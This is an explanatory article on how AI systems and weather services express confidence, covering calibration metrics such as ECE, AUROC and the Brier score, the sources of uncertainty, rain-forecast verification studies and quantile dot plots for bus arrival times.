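# Communicating AI uncertainty to users and checking expressed confidence against reliability

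## Confidence, accuracy and the kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty communication means telling people how far they can rely on a claim. Many AI products do this. A weather app shows a percentage beside a rain cloud, a tool that predicts protein structures colours the doubtful parts of a molecule, and a chatbot writes "probably" or declines to answer. These signals can differ from the system's actual reliability. If answers marked 90% confident are correct only 80% of the time, the system is overconfident. Most methods for checking this come from weather forecasting, and they apply to any system that attaches a degree of confidence to its output.

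Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the road bridge in a small town opened, and the chatbot replies that it "almost certainly" opened in 1931. The bridge actually opened in 1936. Internal confidence is an estimate of the model's own certainty about its answer. Developers can derive it from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens (the word fragments in which it writes), from its hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to each token), or from the agreement among repeated answers. If the model answers 1931 in six of ten repeats, internal confidence by this last method is 60%. Expressed confidence is the certainty the product conveys to the user, here through the words "almost certainly", which most readers would take to mean well above 60%. Perceived confidence is how certain the user thinks the system is. A fluent sentence with an exact year may raise it further, or the user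 may discount the reply because it came from a chatbot.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared these quantities for 23 open models in seven languages and found that they differ. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best and models' written percentages matched it worst. In a smaller test with free-form answers, token probabilities and hedges (words or phrases that weaken a claim) both matched accuracy poorly, though hedges did slightly better. Token probabilities in running text partly reflect how fluent the wording is.

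Estimates of a model's internal confidence also depend on how it is measured. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators to the same reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before answering. On a set of very hard expert questions, the open model QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses hidden states, 0.70 by agreement among repeated samples and 0.61 by token probabilities. It answered 11% of the questions correctly. The estimates differ partly because they use different units. The token score is a rescaled logarithm, so 0.61 does not mean a 61% chance of success. But anyone who reports that a chatbot's words match its "real" certainty needs to name the estimator, because another one may give a different result.

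### Calibration

The bridge answer alone cannot show whether the chatbot's confidence matches its accuracy. A system that is right 90% of the time when it claims 90% confidence will still get one in ten of those answers wrong. Checking the match requires many answers, so suppose the chatbot answers 100 questions and marks each answer with one of two confidence percentages.

| Confidence shown | Answers | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
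|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| All (mean 78%) | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so about 80% of the outputs given 80% confidence are correct. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group of answers against the confidence shown. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The chatbot is calibrated at 60% confidence, where its point (0.6, 0.6) lies on the diagonal, but overconfident at 90%, where its point (0.9, 0.8) falls below it. A good diagram also shows how many answers each point represents.

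Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each group, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, ignore its sign, and weight it by the group's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where n is the size of the group and N the total. For the chatbot this gives 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.06. Subtracting overall accuracy from mean confidence (78% minus 72%) happens to give the same figure, but only because neither group is underconfident. Had 28 of the 40 less confident answers been correct, the two averages would have moved closer, to 78% and 76%, while ECE would have risen to 0.10.

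ECE has weaknesses that matter to anyone reading it in a product's documentation. It depends on how the analyst groups the answers. It is also noisy, since 48 correct answers out of 60 fit a true accuracy anywhere from about 68% to 88%. Because ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike as error, chance alone gives even a perfectly calibrated system a score above zero. A group can also look well calibrated because errors within it cancel out. Suppose the 40 answers at 60% include 20 on history, of which 18 are correct, and 20 on medicine, of which 6 are correct. The group still contributes zero to ECE, yet a patient who trusts the 60% gets a correct answer only 30% of the time. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of a chosen set of subgroups.

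### Discrimination

A chatbot could reach an ECE of zero on these 100 questions by printing 72% beside every answer, even with no insight into any of them. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system that always reports the overall rate is calibrated, but its reports carry no information about the case at hand. They therefore don't help a user decide which answers to look up.

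It lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence to separate correct outputs from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that meet a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers that meet it, as the threshold varies. AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

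The 72 correct and 28 wrong answers form 2,016 pairs. In 48 × 16 = 768 of them, the correct answer has 90% and the wrong one 60%. In another 960 pairs the marks tie. So

AUROC = (768 + 960/2) / 2,016 ≈ 0.62

which is better than guessing, but not by much. In practical terms, a user who accepts only the answers at 90% raises accuracy from 72% to 80%, gives up 40 answers to do so, and loses 24 correct ones among them. The system that always says 72% has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

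AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it doesn't measure whether they match the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot printed 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%, AUROC would stay at 0.62. ECE measures that match but not how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so users need both figures.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

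Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. For the chatbot, each of the 48 correct answers given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.81. At 60% confidence, each of the 24 correct answers adds 0.16 and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.36. The total is 19.8 across 100 answers, so the chatbot's score is 0.198. The system that always gives 72% confidence scores 0.2016.

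Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. The problem, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, described it, was that forecasters might announce something other than what they believed because the scoring system rewarded it. Squared error removes the temptation. If an answer has a true chance q of being correct and the system states p, the expected penalty is

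(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The smallest value comes from stating p = q. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, an honest 60% costs 0.24 on average, while a bold 100% costs 0.40. (Brier's original formula added up the error for "rain" and the error for "no rain", so its values run from 0 to 2, twice those in use today.)

The same algebra lets an analyst take the score apart. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three terms, which verification guides such as that of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research call reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

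Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration penalty, the weighted average of (confidence − accuracy)² over the groups. Despite the name, a smaller value is better. For the chatbot, it is 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall 72%. Here it is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.72)² = 0.0096. A larger value is better, so resolution is subtracted. The last term, 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016, depends only on the overall accuracy, so the confidence display does not affect it. The total is 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198.

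The split shows what a developer would achieve by correcting only the chatbot's confidence label, for example from 90% to 80%.

| System | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Base uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 90% and 60% | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.0096 | 0.2016 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| Relabelled, 80% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.0096 | 0.2016 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| Always 72% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |

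Relabelling removes the overconfidence completely but does not improve discrimination. Improving discrimination is harder because it requires better information about which answers are wrong. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, since useful forecasts tend to lie near 0 or 1.

Base uncertainty is the largest part of all three scores, so comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions can mislead. On an easy set where the chatbot is right 95% of the time, showing 95% beside every answer would score 0.0475. That is far better than any score in the table, but it is no more informative than "always 72%".

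### Why an answer is uncertain

None of these measures shows why an answer is doubtful, but what a user should do about it depends on the reason. The bridge can illustrate each kind of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome variability | Will high winds close the bridge next Tuesday? | Wait, or plan for both outcomes |
| Model error | The model has learned 1931 instead of 1936 | Check another source |
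| Missing input | Can my lorry cross? The user has not given its weight | Supply the weight |
| Out-of-distribution input | A photograph of a handwritten ledger goes to a system built for printed text | Go elsewhere: to an archivist or a suitable tool |
| Outdated knowledge | The bridge closed for repairs after the model's training data ended | Find a current source, or have the chatbot search for one |
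| Ambiguous question | The town has two bridges | Rephrase, and name the bridge |

Outcome variability is uncertainty that remains because the same known conditions can lead to different outcomes. A better model does not remove it. Its size is rarely measurable from real data because each case happens only once, so Dai and colleagues built simulated worlds in which they could calculate it. One of their cases describes a scientific paper under review, and the true probability of acceptance given that description is 0.860. The best possible predictor would predict acceptance and still be wrong for 14% of papers with that description, so a second opinion on such a case wastes the user's time.

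A second opinion is needed to catch model error, because the model's internal confidence may not reveal it. A model that has firmly learned a wrong year, such as 1931, will give it ten times out of ten. Outdated knowledge produces equally consistent answers, but ones that used to be correct. Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data developers used to train or test the system, make calibration measurements unreliable. An ECE of 0.02 on printed pages is no evidence that the system is well calibrated on handwriting. Some products try to detect such inputs and refuse them.

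Missing input and ambiguity are common in conversation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone who asks, without naming a country, when the first Harry Potter film came out. They cite an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, are ambiguous. More training data cannot fix this, because the question itself leaves out information the answer depends on. The user cannot always supply that information either. The lorry driver, for example, may not know the weight.

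A single confidence score cannot distinguish these kinds of uncertainty, and it errs in predictable directions when used to represent them all. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports the clearest test, using 539 questions written in three versions each. One version had a single right answer, so lack of knowledge was the only source of doubt. Another accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"). The third was too vague to answer without clarification. The study applied 16 methods of estimating confidence to five language models and measured how well each method ranked good answers above bad ones, on a scale where 0 is random ranking and 1 is ideal ranking.

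On average across the models, every method did best when the only source of uncertainty was what the model knew. The top method in that case fell from a score of 0.64 to 0.39 when several answers were acceptable, and the score for stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.26. If a model knows two correct answers and is equally likely to give either, each gets a probability of one half, so the model looks unsure even though both answers are right. With N equally good answers, the usual uncertainty score rises to log N. Vague questions had the opposite effect. Models almost never asked what the user meant but picked one reading and kept to it, so their answers agreed with one another and confidence looked high. The questions were short, factual and in English, and the main tests used older models, but a limited check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline.

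Some of these cases can be told apart without looking inside the model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) measured how much a model's uncertainty dropped when questions were clarified. The drop was largest where the paper had attributed the uncertainty to ambiguity (37% for one Llama model) and smallest where it had attributed the uncertainty to missing knowledge. A product could run the same check with its user, though the user would have to answer an extra question.

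### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Technical papers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard illustration: no extra context or training data lets a model predict a fair coin flip with more than 50% accuracy, whereas more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Under this scheme, outcome variability is aleatoric, while model error and outdated knowledge are epistemic.

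A common way to calculate the split uses several plausible versions of a model. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty:

total entropy = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement among them

The versions' average uncertainty counts as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. Suppose that two versions both give a 50% chance that the bridge will close. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version says 0% and the other 100%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but all of it is now epistemic. The split is appealing because a display that shows only "50%" hides this difference.

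The same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict better than chance. *JUCAL* (2026) adds that measuring more features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. Dai and colleagues designed simulated worlds in which every outcome follows from a fixed rule and looks random only because the description leaves out some of the facts. In these worlds, outcome variability and missing input differ only in whether anyone can supply those facts.

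Kirchhof and colleagues argue that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other even in tiny examples. If only two candidate models remain, and one predicts 0% while the other predicts 100%, researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would call it maximal. Those who define it by the number of models still in play would say there is almost none. Those who define it by distance from the training data couldn't answer without knowing where the input lies. Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate. In 2024 experiments cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, Mucsányi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" scores of many methods, so the two scores were largely redundant.

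Conversation further complicates the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, because a chatbot may be able to ask for missing information. The missing country in the film question is irreducible if the chatbot must answer immediately, but reducible if it can ask the user a short question first. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such ambiguity as aleatoric because even a perfect model could not resolve it, while *Why Don't You Know?* stresses that clarification does resolve it. The survey is correct about chatbots that must answer immediately, and *Why Don't You Know?* is correct about those that can ask.

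Epistemic uncertainty is standardly defined as uncertainty that more data can reduce. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) challenges this definition with a proof. Young imagines a hidden coin that determines the outcome in place B and has no effect in place A. All the training data come from A, but the question concerns B. A million more examples from A leave the uncertainty at one full bit, while a single example from B removes it. This uncertainty counts as epistemic under the standard formula but not under the standard definition. Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data a developer can collect, and divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that needs data from somewhere else. Out-of-distribution inputs often involve the second kind. For example, another thousand printed pages may not teach a system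 to read the ledger. Young also proves that disagreement among trained models, the usual warning sign, can shrink to zero while the uncertainty remains, because the models all learned the same thing from A.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, think that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many distinct quantities. They propose starting from the decision a person faces and measuring uncertainty as the loss that person should expect from the best action given their current beliefs. Someone writing a pub quiz and someone driving a lorry over a bridge would then rightly attach different amounts of uncertainty to the same prediction about the bridge, because an error would have different consequences for each.

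Even Kirchhof and colleagues grant that the old pair of terms still conveys a rough intention and helps developers choose which training examples to collect. For chatbot users, they would prefer an explanation of the possible answers, why the system cannot choose between them and what would settle the question. They reserve plain numbers for software, which can compare 0.6 with a threshold more easily than it can interpret a paragraph.

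## Rain forecasts and how their probabilities are checked

In 1965 the US National Weather Service began including a probability of rain in its public forecasts nationwide. Researchers have compared such probabilities with rain gauge readings for decades, so rain forecasts are one of the best-documented cases of a confidence figure that ordinary people see every day.

### What "30%" refers to

A forecast of "30% chance of rain" means a 30% probability that at least a minimum amount of rain will fall at one place within a set period. The National Weather Service fact sheet *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?* sets the amount at 0.01 inch (about 0.25 mm) of rain or melted snow and allows periods of 1 to 12 hours. The percentage doesn't indicate how hard or how long it will rain.

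The probability of rain depends on the length of the period a forecast covers. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked forecasts for 734 US weather stations and found rain in about 22% of 12-hour windows but about 31% of full days. Two apps using the same underlying forecast should therefore show different percentages for tomorrow if one covers the daytime and the other covers 24 hours.

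A rain probability also depends on whether it refers to a single point or a whole area. Suppose showers have a 50% chance of forming somewhere in a county and would cover 60% of it on average if they did. The chance of rain is then 50% somewhere in the county but 30% at an average spot. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, show that the average chance at a point always equals the expected share of the area that gets wet. "Rain over 30% of the area" therefore describes the long-run average rather than tomorrow, when the whole county may stay dry.

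Professional forecasters also confuse these quantities. Murphy and Winkler asked 14 forecasters in St Louis for the chance of rain at each of five gauges and the chance of rain anywhere in the metropolitan area. Rain at any gauge is also rain in the area, so the area figure should never be lower than the figure for a gauge, but it was lower in 59 of 770 forecasts. An earlier survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters found that they often used definitions other than the official one.

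Those forecasters gave their own judgement. Today the number usually starts from an ensemble, a set of computer simulations that begin from slightly different estimates of the present weather. The estimates vary because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small differences grow. Simply Statistics' *On weather forecasts, Nate Silver, and the politicization of statistical illiteracy* (2012) explains that the percentage is the fraction of simulations in which it rains at that place. If 15 of 50 runs put at least 0.01 inch on a town between 7 am and 7 pm, the raw probability is 30%. Because all 50 runs share the model's faults, forecasters often correct the raw figure against past outcomes or adjust it by hand.

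### How often it rained

Murphy and Winkler went on to examine results from US forecasters' routine work and from experiments. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) they concluded that forecasters could produce reliable probabilities. A sample of Weather Service forecasts that they analysed that year had a skill score of about 31%. The skill score compares a forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always states the overall frequency of rain:

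skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / Brier score of the constant forecast)

A skill score of zero means the forecasts are no better than the constant forecast, and a negative score means they are worse. The chatbot in the previous section scored 0.198 against the constant forecast's 0.2016, so its skill would be about 2%.

Bickel and Kim (2008) did a similar check of The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster and website, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. The company did not archive its forecasts, so the pair copied them from its website every day for 14 months. They then compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 US cities with hourly records from nearby gauges.

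| Days ahead | Average chance stated | Rain occurred | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 36% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8% |

Users could take The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts at face value when they were between 40% and 90%, but low forecasts greatly overstated the chance of rain. Of the 4,930 same-day forecasts of 20%, only 5.5% were followed by rain, or about 270 instead of the expected 986. Chance cannot explain that gap, because if 20% had been right and the forecasts independent of one another, the observed frequency would have fallen between 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 out of 100 samples of that size. Same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain most from April to September, when they averaged 26.2% and it rained 17.6% of the time.

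The long-range forecasts had a different fault. Although weather is harder to predict eight days out, a forecaster who knows little can stay well calibrated by keeping close to the overall frequency of rain, about 21%. The Weather Channel's computers instead often gave probabilities far from it. The most common eight-day forecast was 60%, which appeared 4,082 times out of 16,815, while 50% appeared only 95 times. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, whatever the forecast. Human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts beyond six days, and Bickel and Kim credit them with much of the better performance at shorter range.

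The later study by Bickel and colleagues covered 12.8 million forecasts from three providers between 2008 and 2010. By then, the Weather Channel had nearly stopped overstating the chance of summer rain in its one-day forecasts, which averaged 22.5%, while it rained 21.8% of the time. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. When the company gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it gave 80%.

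The National Weather Service's rain probabilities were too low. Its three-day summer forecasts averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. Part of the gap comes from how the agency's website displayed the forecasts. It did not show 0% and usually left out 10%, and the researchers counted a blank as zero, reasonably assuming that most users would too. Even so, the agency's forecasts had more skill than the Weather Channel's, with 47% against 42% for the next day in the cool season. The researchers concluded that the commercial forecasts generally added no skill. The third provider, CustomWeather, gave percentages to the nearest whole number. In most cases, a forecast one percentage point higher did mean that rain was more likely, at least up to six days ahead.

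### Why a forecaster might overstate rain

The statistician Nate Silver popularised the idea that commercial forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain on purpose. In a passage from *The Signal and the Noise*, reproduced in the blog post *tut tut tut looks like rain* (2012), Silver explains that audiences forgive a sunny day after a forecast of rain but blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former Weather Channel vice president, told Silver that an unbiased forecast would probably get the company into trouble.

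A small change to the Brier score, which normally rewards honest forecasts, shows how this would work. Suppose that the public's anger counts w times as much when it rains, so that a forecaster who states p pays w(1 − p)² after rain and p² after a dry day. If the true chance is q, the cheapest number to state is

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 4.75, a true chance of 5% becomes a stated 20%, which is close to what Bickel and Kim found. But the same w would turn a true 40% into 76%, and the Weather Channel's same-day 40% forecasts were well calibrated. If fear of complaints applied evenly across the scale, it should have distorted the middle even more than the bottom. Gizmodo's *why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us* gives a motive that fits better, which is that forecasters raise a 10% chance to 20% because people ignore 10%.

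Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, offer a more mundane explanation. The Weather Channel's forecasters edited descriptions rather than percentages, changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example. Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seems to have treated all dry values as nearly equivalent, so a 5% chance could easily become 20% without anyone intending it. The gauge records are not enough to determine which explanation is right, and both may be.

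According to Bickel and colleagues, the Weather Channel had a policy of avoiding forecasts of a 50% chance of rain because it thought users would take them as an admission of ignorance. But a 50% chance is an informative forecast where rain falls on about a fifth of days, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse.

### How people read the number

A perfectly calibrated 30% forecast is of limited use to someone who misunderstands what it means. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York to choose the best and worst of three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of respondents in New York chose it as the best reading, but only a fifth to a third in the European cities did. European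 respondents preferred "30% of the time" and most often chose the correct reading as the worst. Some respondents gave other interpretations, such as that three in ten meteorologists expect rain.

People who had lived with rain probabilities in the media for a larger share of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2). Official explanations may have added to the misunderstanding. The Dutch weather institute's website explained 10–30% as rain "almost nowhere" and 70–90% as rain in almost all regions, which encourages people to read the percentage as the share of the area that will get rain. The Birmingham, Alabama, office of the National Weather Service likewise publishes a table that pairs percentages with "areal qualifiers", such as "isolated" for 10%.

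Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, gave a questionnaire to 79 people in Eugene, Oregon, most of them students. The respondents understood the probability in a rain forecast better than the event it referred to. Ninety per cent correctly interpreted a stated probability, but only 39% knew that the forecast referred to rain at a particular point, and 56% thought it meant rain somewhere in the area. Leaving out the number did not prevent this confusion, as only 28% got the place right when the forecast was "precipitation is likely today".

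The two surveys tested different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable. A New Yorker who chose "days like tomorrow" might still have thought the forecast covered the whole city. Some people may also have understood the idea but rejected the odd phrase "30% of the days like tomorrow". When Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people to explain in their own words, many just restated the probability.

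Misreading the forecast also seems to do only modest practical harm. People who chose the correct reading would take an umbrella at an average chance of rain of 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose the time reading and 51% for those who chose the region reading. The misreading could do more harm when the duration or coverage of rain matters, as it does for a builder pouring concrete.

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating what the percentage is a percentage of. Joslyn, Nadav-Greenberg and Nichols (2009), in *Probability of Precipitation*, found that fewer students mistook the number for a share of time or area when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. "30% chance of rain, 70% chance of no rain" is hard to misread as certain rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area.

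### AI ensembles

AI models trained on decades of past weather can now produce ensembles much faster than physics simulations can. They differ in how they vary the runs. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented one such model, GenCast, in *Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2024). It is a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. For every 12-hour step, it starts from random noise and refines it into a weather map that could plausibly follow the previous two, so runs with different noise produce different forecasts.

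The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AIFS ensemble into daily operation in July 2025. The ensemble varies its runs by adding noise inside the network and changing the starting conditions. Its developers trained it on a form of the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for the question "will the value exceed x?" over every possible x. This score penalizes runs that cluster too tightly or scatter too widely. Google's WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, uses a similar score. It represents variability in outcomes by altering the whole network with a short list of random numbers for each run, and it represents model error by combining several separately trained networks.

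In tests on the weather of 2019, GenCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, and the spread of its runs matched its errors about as well as the physics ensemble's did. Google reported that WeatherNext 2 improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of variables and lead times. ECMWF reported that its AIFS ensemble improved on its physics ensemble by up to 20% on some measures. However, GenCast's 1,320 targets covered temperature, wind, pressure and humidity but not rainfall, because the historical dataset used as the truth is less dependable for rain.

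Results on extremes depend on how extreme the event is. GenCast did better than the physics ensemble on unusually hot, cold and windy conditions, which are rare at any one place but common across the globe. However, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, found that leading AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind and did worse than ECMWF's physics model. They tested models that give a single forecast, so the result does not transfer directly to ensembles, but a record is by definition outside the range of past observations at that place.

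Google has said that WeatherNext 2 supports the forecasts in Search, Gemini, Google Maps and the weather app on its Pixel phones. Users see an icon and a percentage, not the spread of the model's runs. Good scores for wind and pressure do not establish that it rains on 30% of the occasions when the app shows 30%. Checking this would require the kind of daily record of forecasts that Bickel and Kim kept.

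### What makes the check possible

That copying worked because the outcome of a rain forecast is known within a day and recorded by a gauge that the forecaster does not control. The definition of rain is also fixed, so anything below 0.01 inch counts as dry for everyone. Even then, the researchers had to discard eight of their original 50 cities because the nearest suitable gauge was too far away or at too different an altitude. They also had to match each provider's hours separately.

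The main advantage in checking rain forecasts is that there are thousands of them for each percentage. Forecasts of rare events lack this advantage, even in meteorology. Suppose a service gives a 1% chance of flooding on 100 separate occasions. If that figure is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that no flood occurs. If the true risk is 2%, there is still a 13% chance, so 100 forecasts without a flood would be little help in telling which figure was correct.

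## Showing several possible outcomes for bus arrivals and image labels

One percentage is enough for a yes-or-no question such as whether it will rain, but a bus can arrive at many different times, and an image classifier may have to choose among a thousand labels. Most products show only one possibility, such as "10 min" or "fox". A quantile dot plot instead shows the predicted range of arrival times as dots that a rider can count, and a conformal prediction set lists enough labels to include the right one at a chosen rate.

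### Twenty dots for one bus

For *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) first surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts bus arrivals in Seattle and other cities. Users commonly complained that they stayed at home because the app showed a delay, and then the bus came on time. A single predicted arrival time doesn't show that risk, so the researchers devised the quantile dot plot.

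To draw one, a designer starts from a model's probability distribution over arrival times and cuts it into 20 slices of equal probability, 5% each. Each slice becomes one dot at the slice's middle value, and dots that fall close together stack into columns. Twenty random draws from the distribution would also produce dots, but the picture would change with every draw. Evenly spaced slices always give the same picture. Here is an invented example in which each column covers one minute:

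| Minutes from now | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary app would show this bus as "10 min". Seven dots lie to the left of the 10-minute column, so a rider who reaches the stop in exactly 10 minutes has a 35% chance of missing the bus. Arriving in 9 minutes lowers the risk to 15% (three dots), and arriving in 8 minutes lowers it to 5% (one dot). Someone on the way to a job interview and someone meeting a friend for lunch can use the same picture to decide how much risk to accept.

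Kay and colleagues tested the design on 541 people, most of whom already used OneBusAway. Participants saw 20 dots, 100 dots, a density curve (a smooth hump whose area shows probability) and a row of 50 stripes that are closer together where arrival is more likely. They estimated probabilities such as the chance that the bus would come within 10 minutes. For a true chance of 50%, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with the curve or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes.

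The researchers think 20 dots worked best because people recognise groups of up to about four at a glance. With 100 dots, they probably stop counting and judge the area, as they would with a curve. Participants were also more confident with 20 dots, and this was the only display where more confident answers tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. But they rated the curve higher for visual appeal, giving it 66 out of 100 and the 20 dots 43.

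Dot plots need a short explanation. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), participants who had never seen a dot plot ranked it as "fuzzier" than a density curve. A second group, who had the dot plot explained to them, ranked it as more concrete.

### Decisions with money at stake

Reading a probability correctly is not the same as acting on it well. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, therefore paid 408 online workers according to when they chose to reach the stop. Each person made up to 40 decisions with one of ten displays:

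- the predicted minute alone, as in an ordinary app
- a sentence giving a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later (three displays)
- an interval plot, with bars covering the middle 50% and 95% of possible arrival times
- a density curve, with or without the middle 50% marked (two displays)
- 20 dots or 50 dots (two displays)
- a cumulative curve, whose height at each moment is the chance that the bus has yet to arrive

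In one scenario, participants were watching television before a brunch with friends. They earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. Anyone who missed the bus had to wait for another, so arriving very early or slightly late reduced their earnings. After each choice, the program drew an arrival time from the predicted distribution and showed the result. The researchers scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrivals, as a share of the best achievable average, so luck did not affect the score.

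By the last decision, people who saw 50 dots earned 97% of the optimum, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only the predicted minute. Their choices were also steadier, with a standard deviation about 4 points lower. People who saw the cumulative curve did nearly as well, although earlier studies had found that the public struggled with such curves. People who saw interval plots or density curves made less consistent decisions.

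People who read the 99% or 60% sentence did almost as well on average as those who saw 20 dots, but people who read the 85% sentence did little better than those who saw no uncertainty. Arithmetic on the brunch scenario shows how an 85% sentence can mislead. Staying home one minute longer gains 8 coins and saves 14 in waiting, a total of 22. If the next bus comes half an hour later, missing the first means roughly 30 minutes less brunch and 30 minutes more waiting, a loss of 840 coins. Another minute at home is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.6 percentage points to the chance of missing the bus.

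For the bus in the example above, the sentence would read "85% chance of arriving in 9 minutes or later". A rider who therefore gets to the stop at 9 minutes gains 44 coins compared with getting there at 7, but the 15% risk of missing the bus costs about 126 coins. The dots show where the risk begins, while the sentence gives only one point on the curve, which the designer chose without knowing how much a rider would lose by missing the bus. Fernandes and colleagues add that people may read both 85% and 99% as "very likely", and that a figure as low as 60% may have made readers more cautious.

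*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023), a later analysis of the experiment, points out that every distribution had a different mean. An ideal reader who knew the full set of distributions could have worked out the whole distribution from the single predicted minute. The dots therefore improved results by making the information easier to use.

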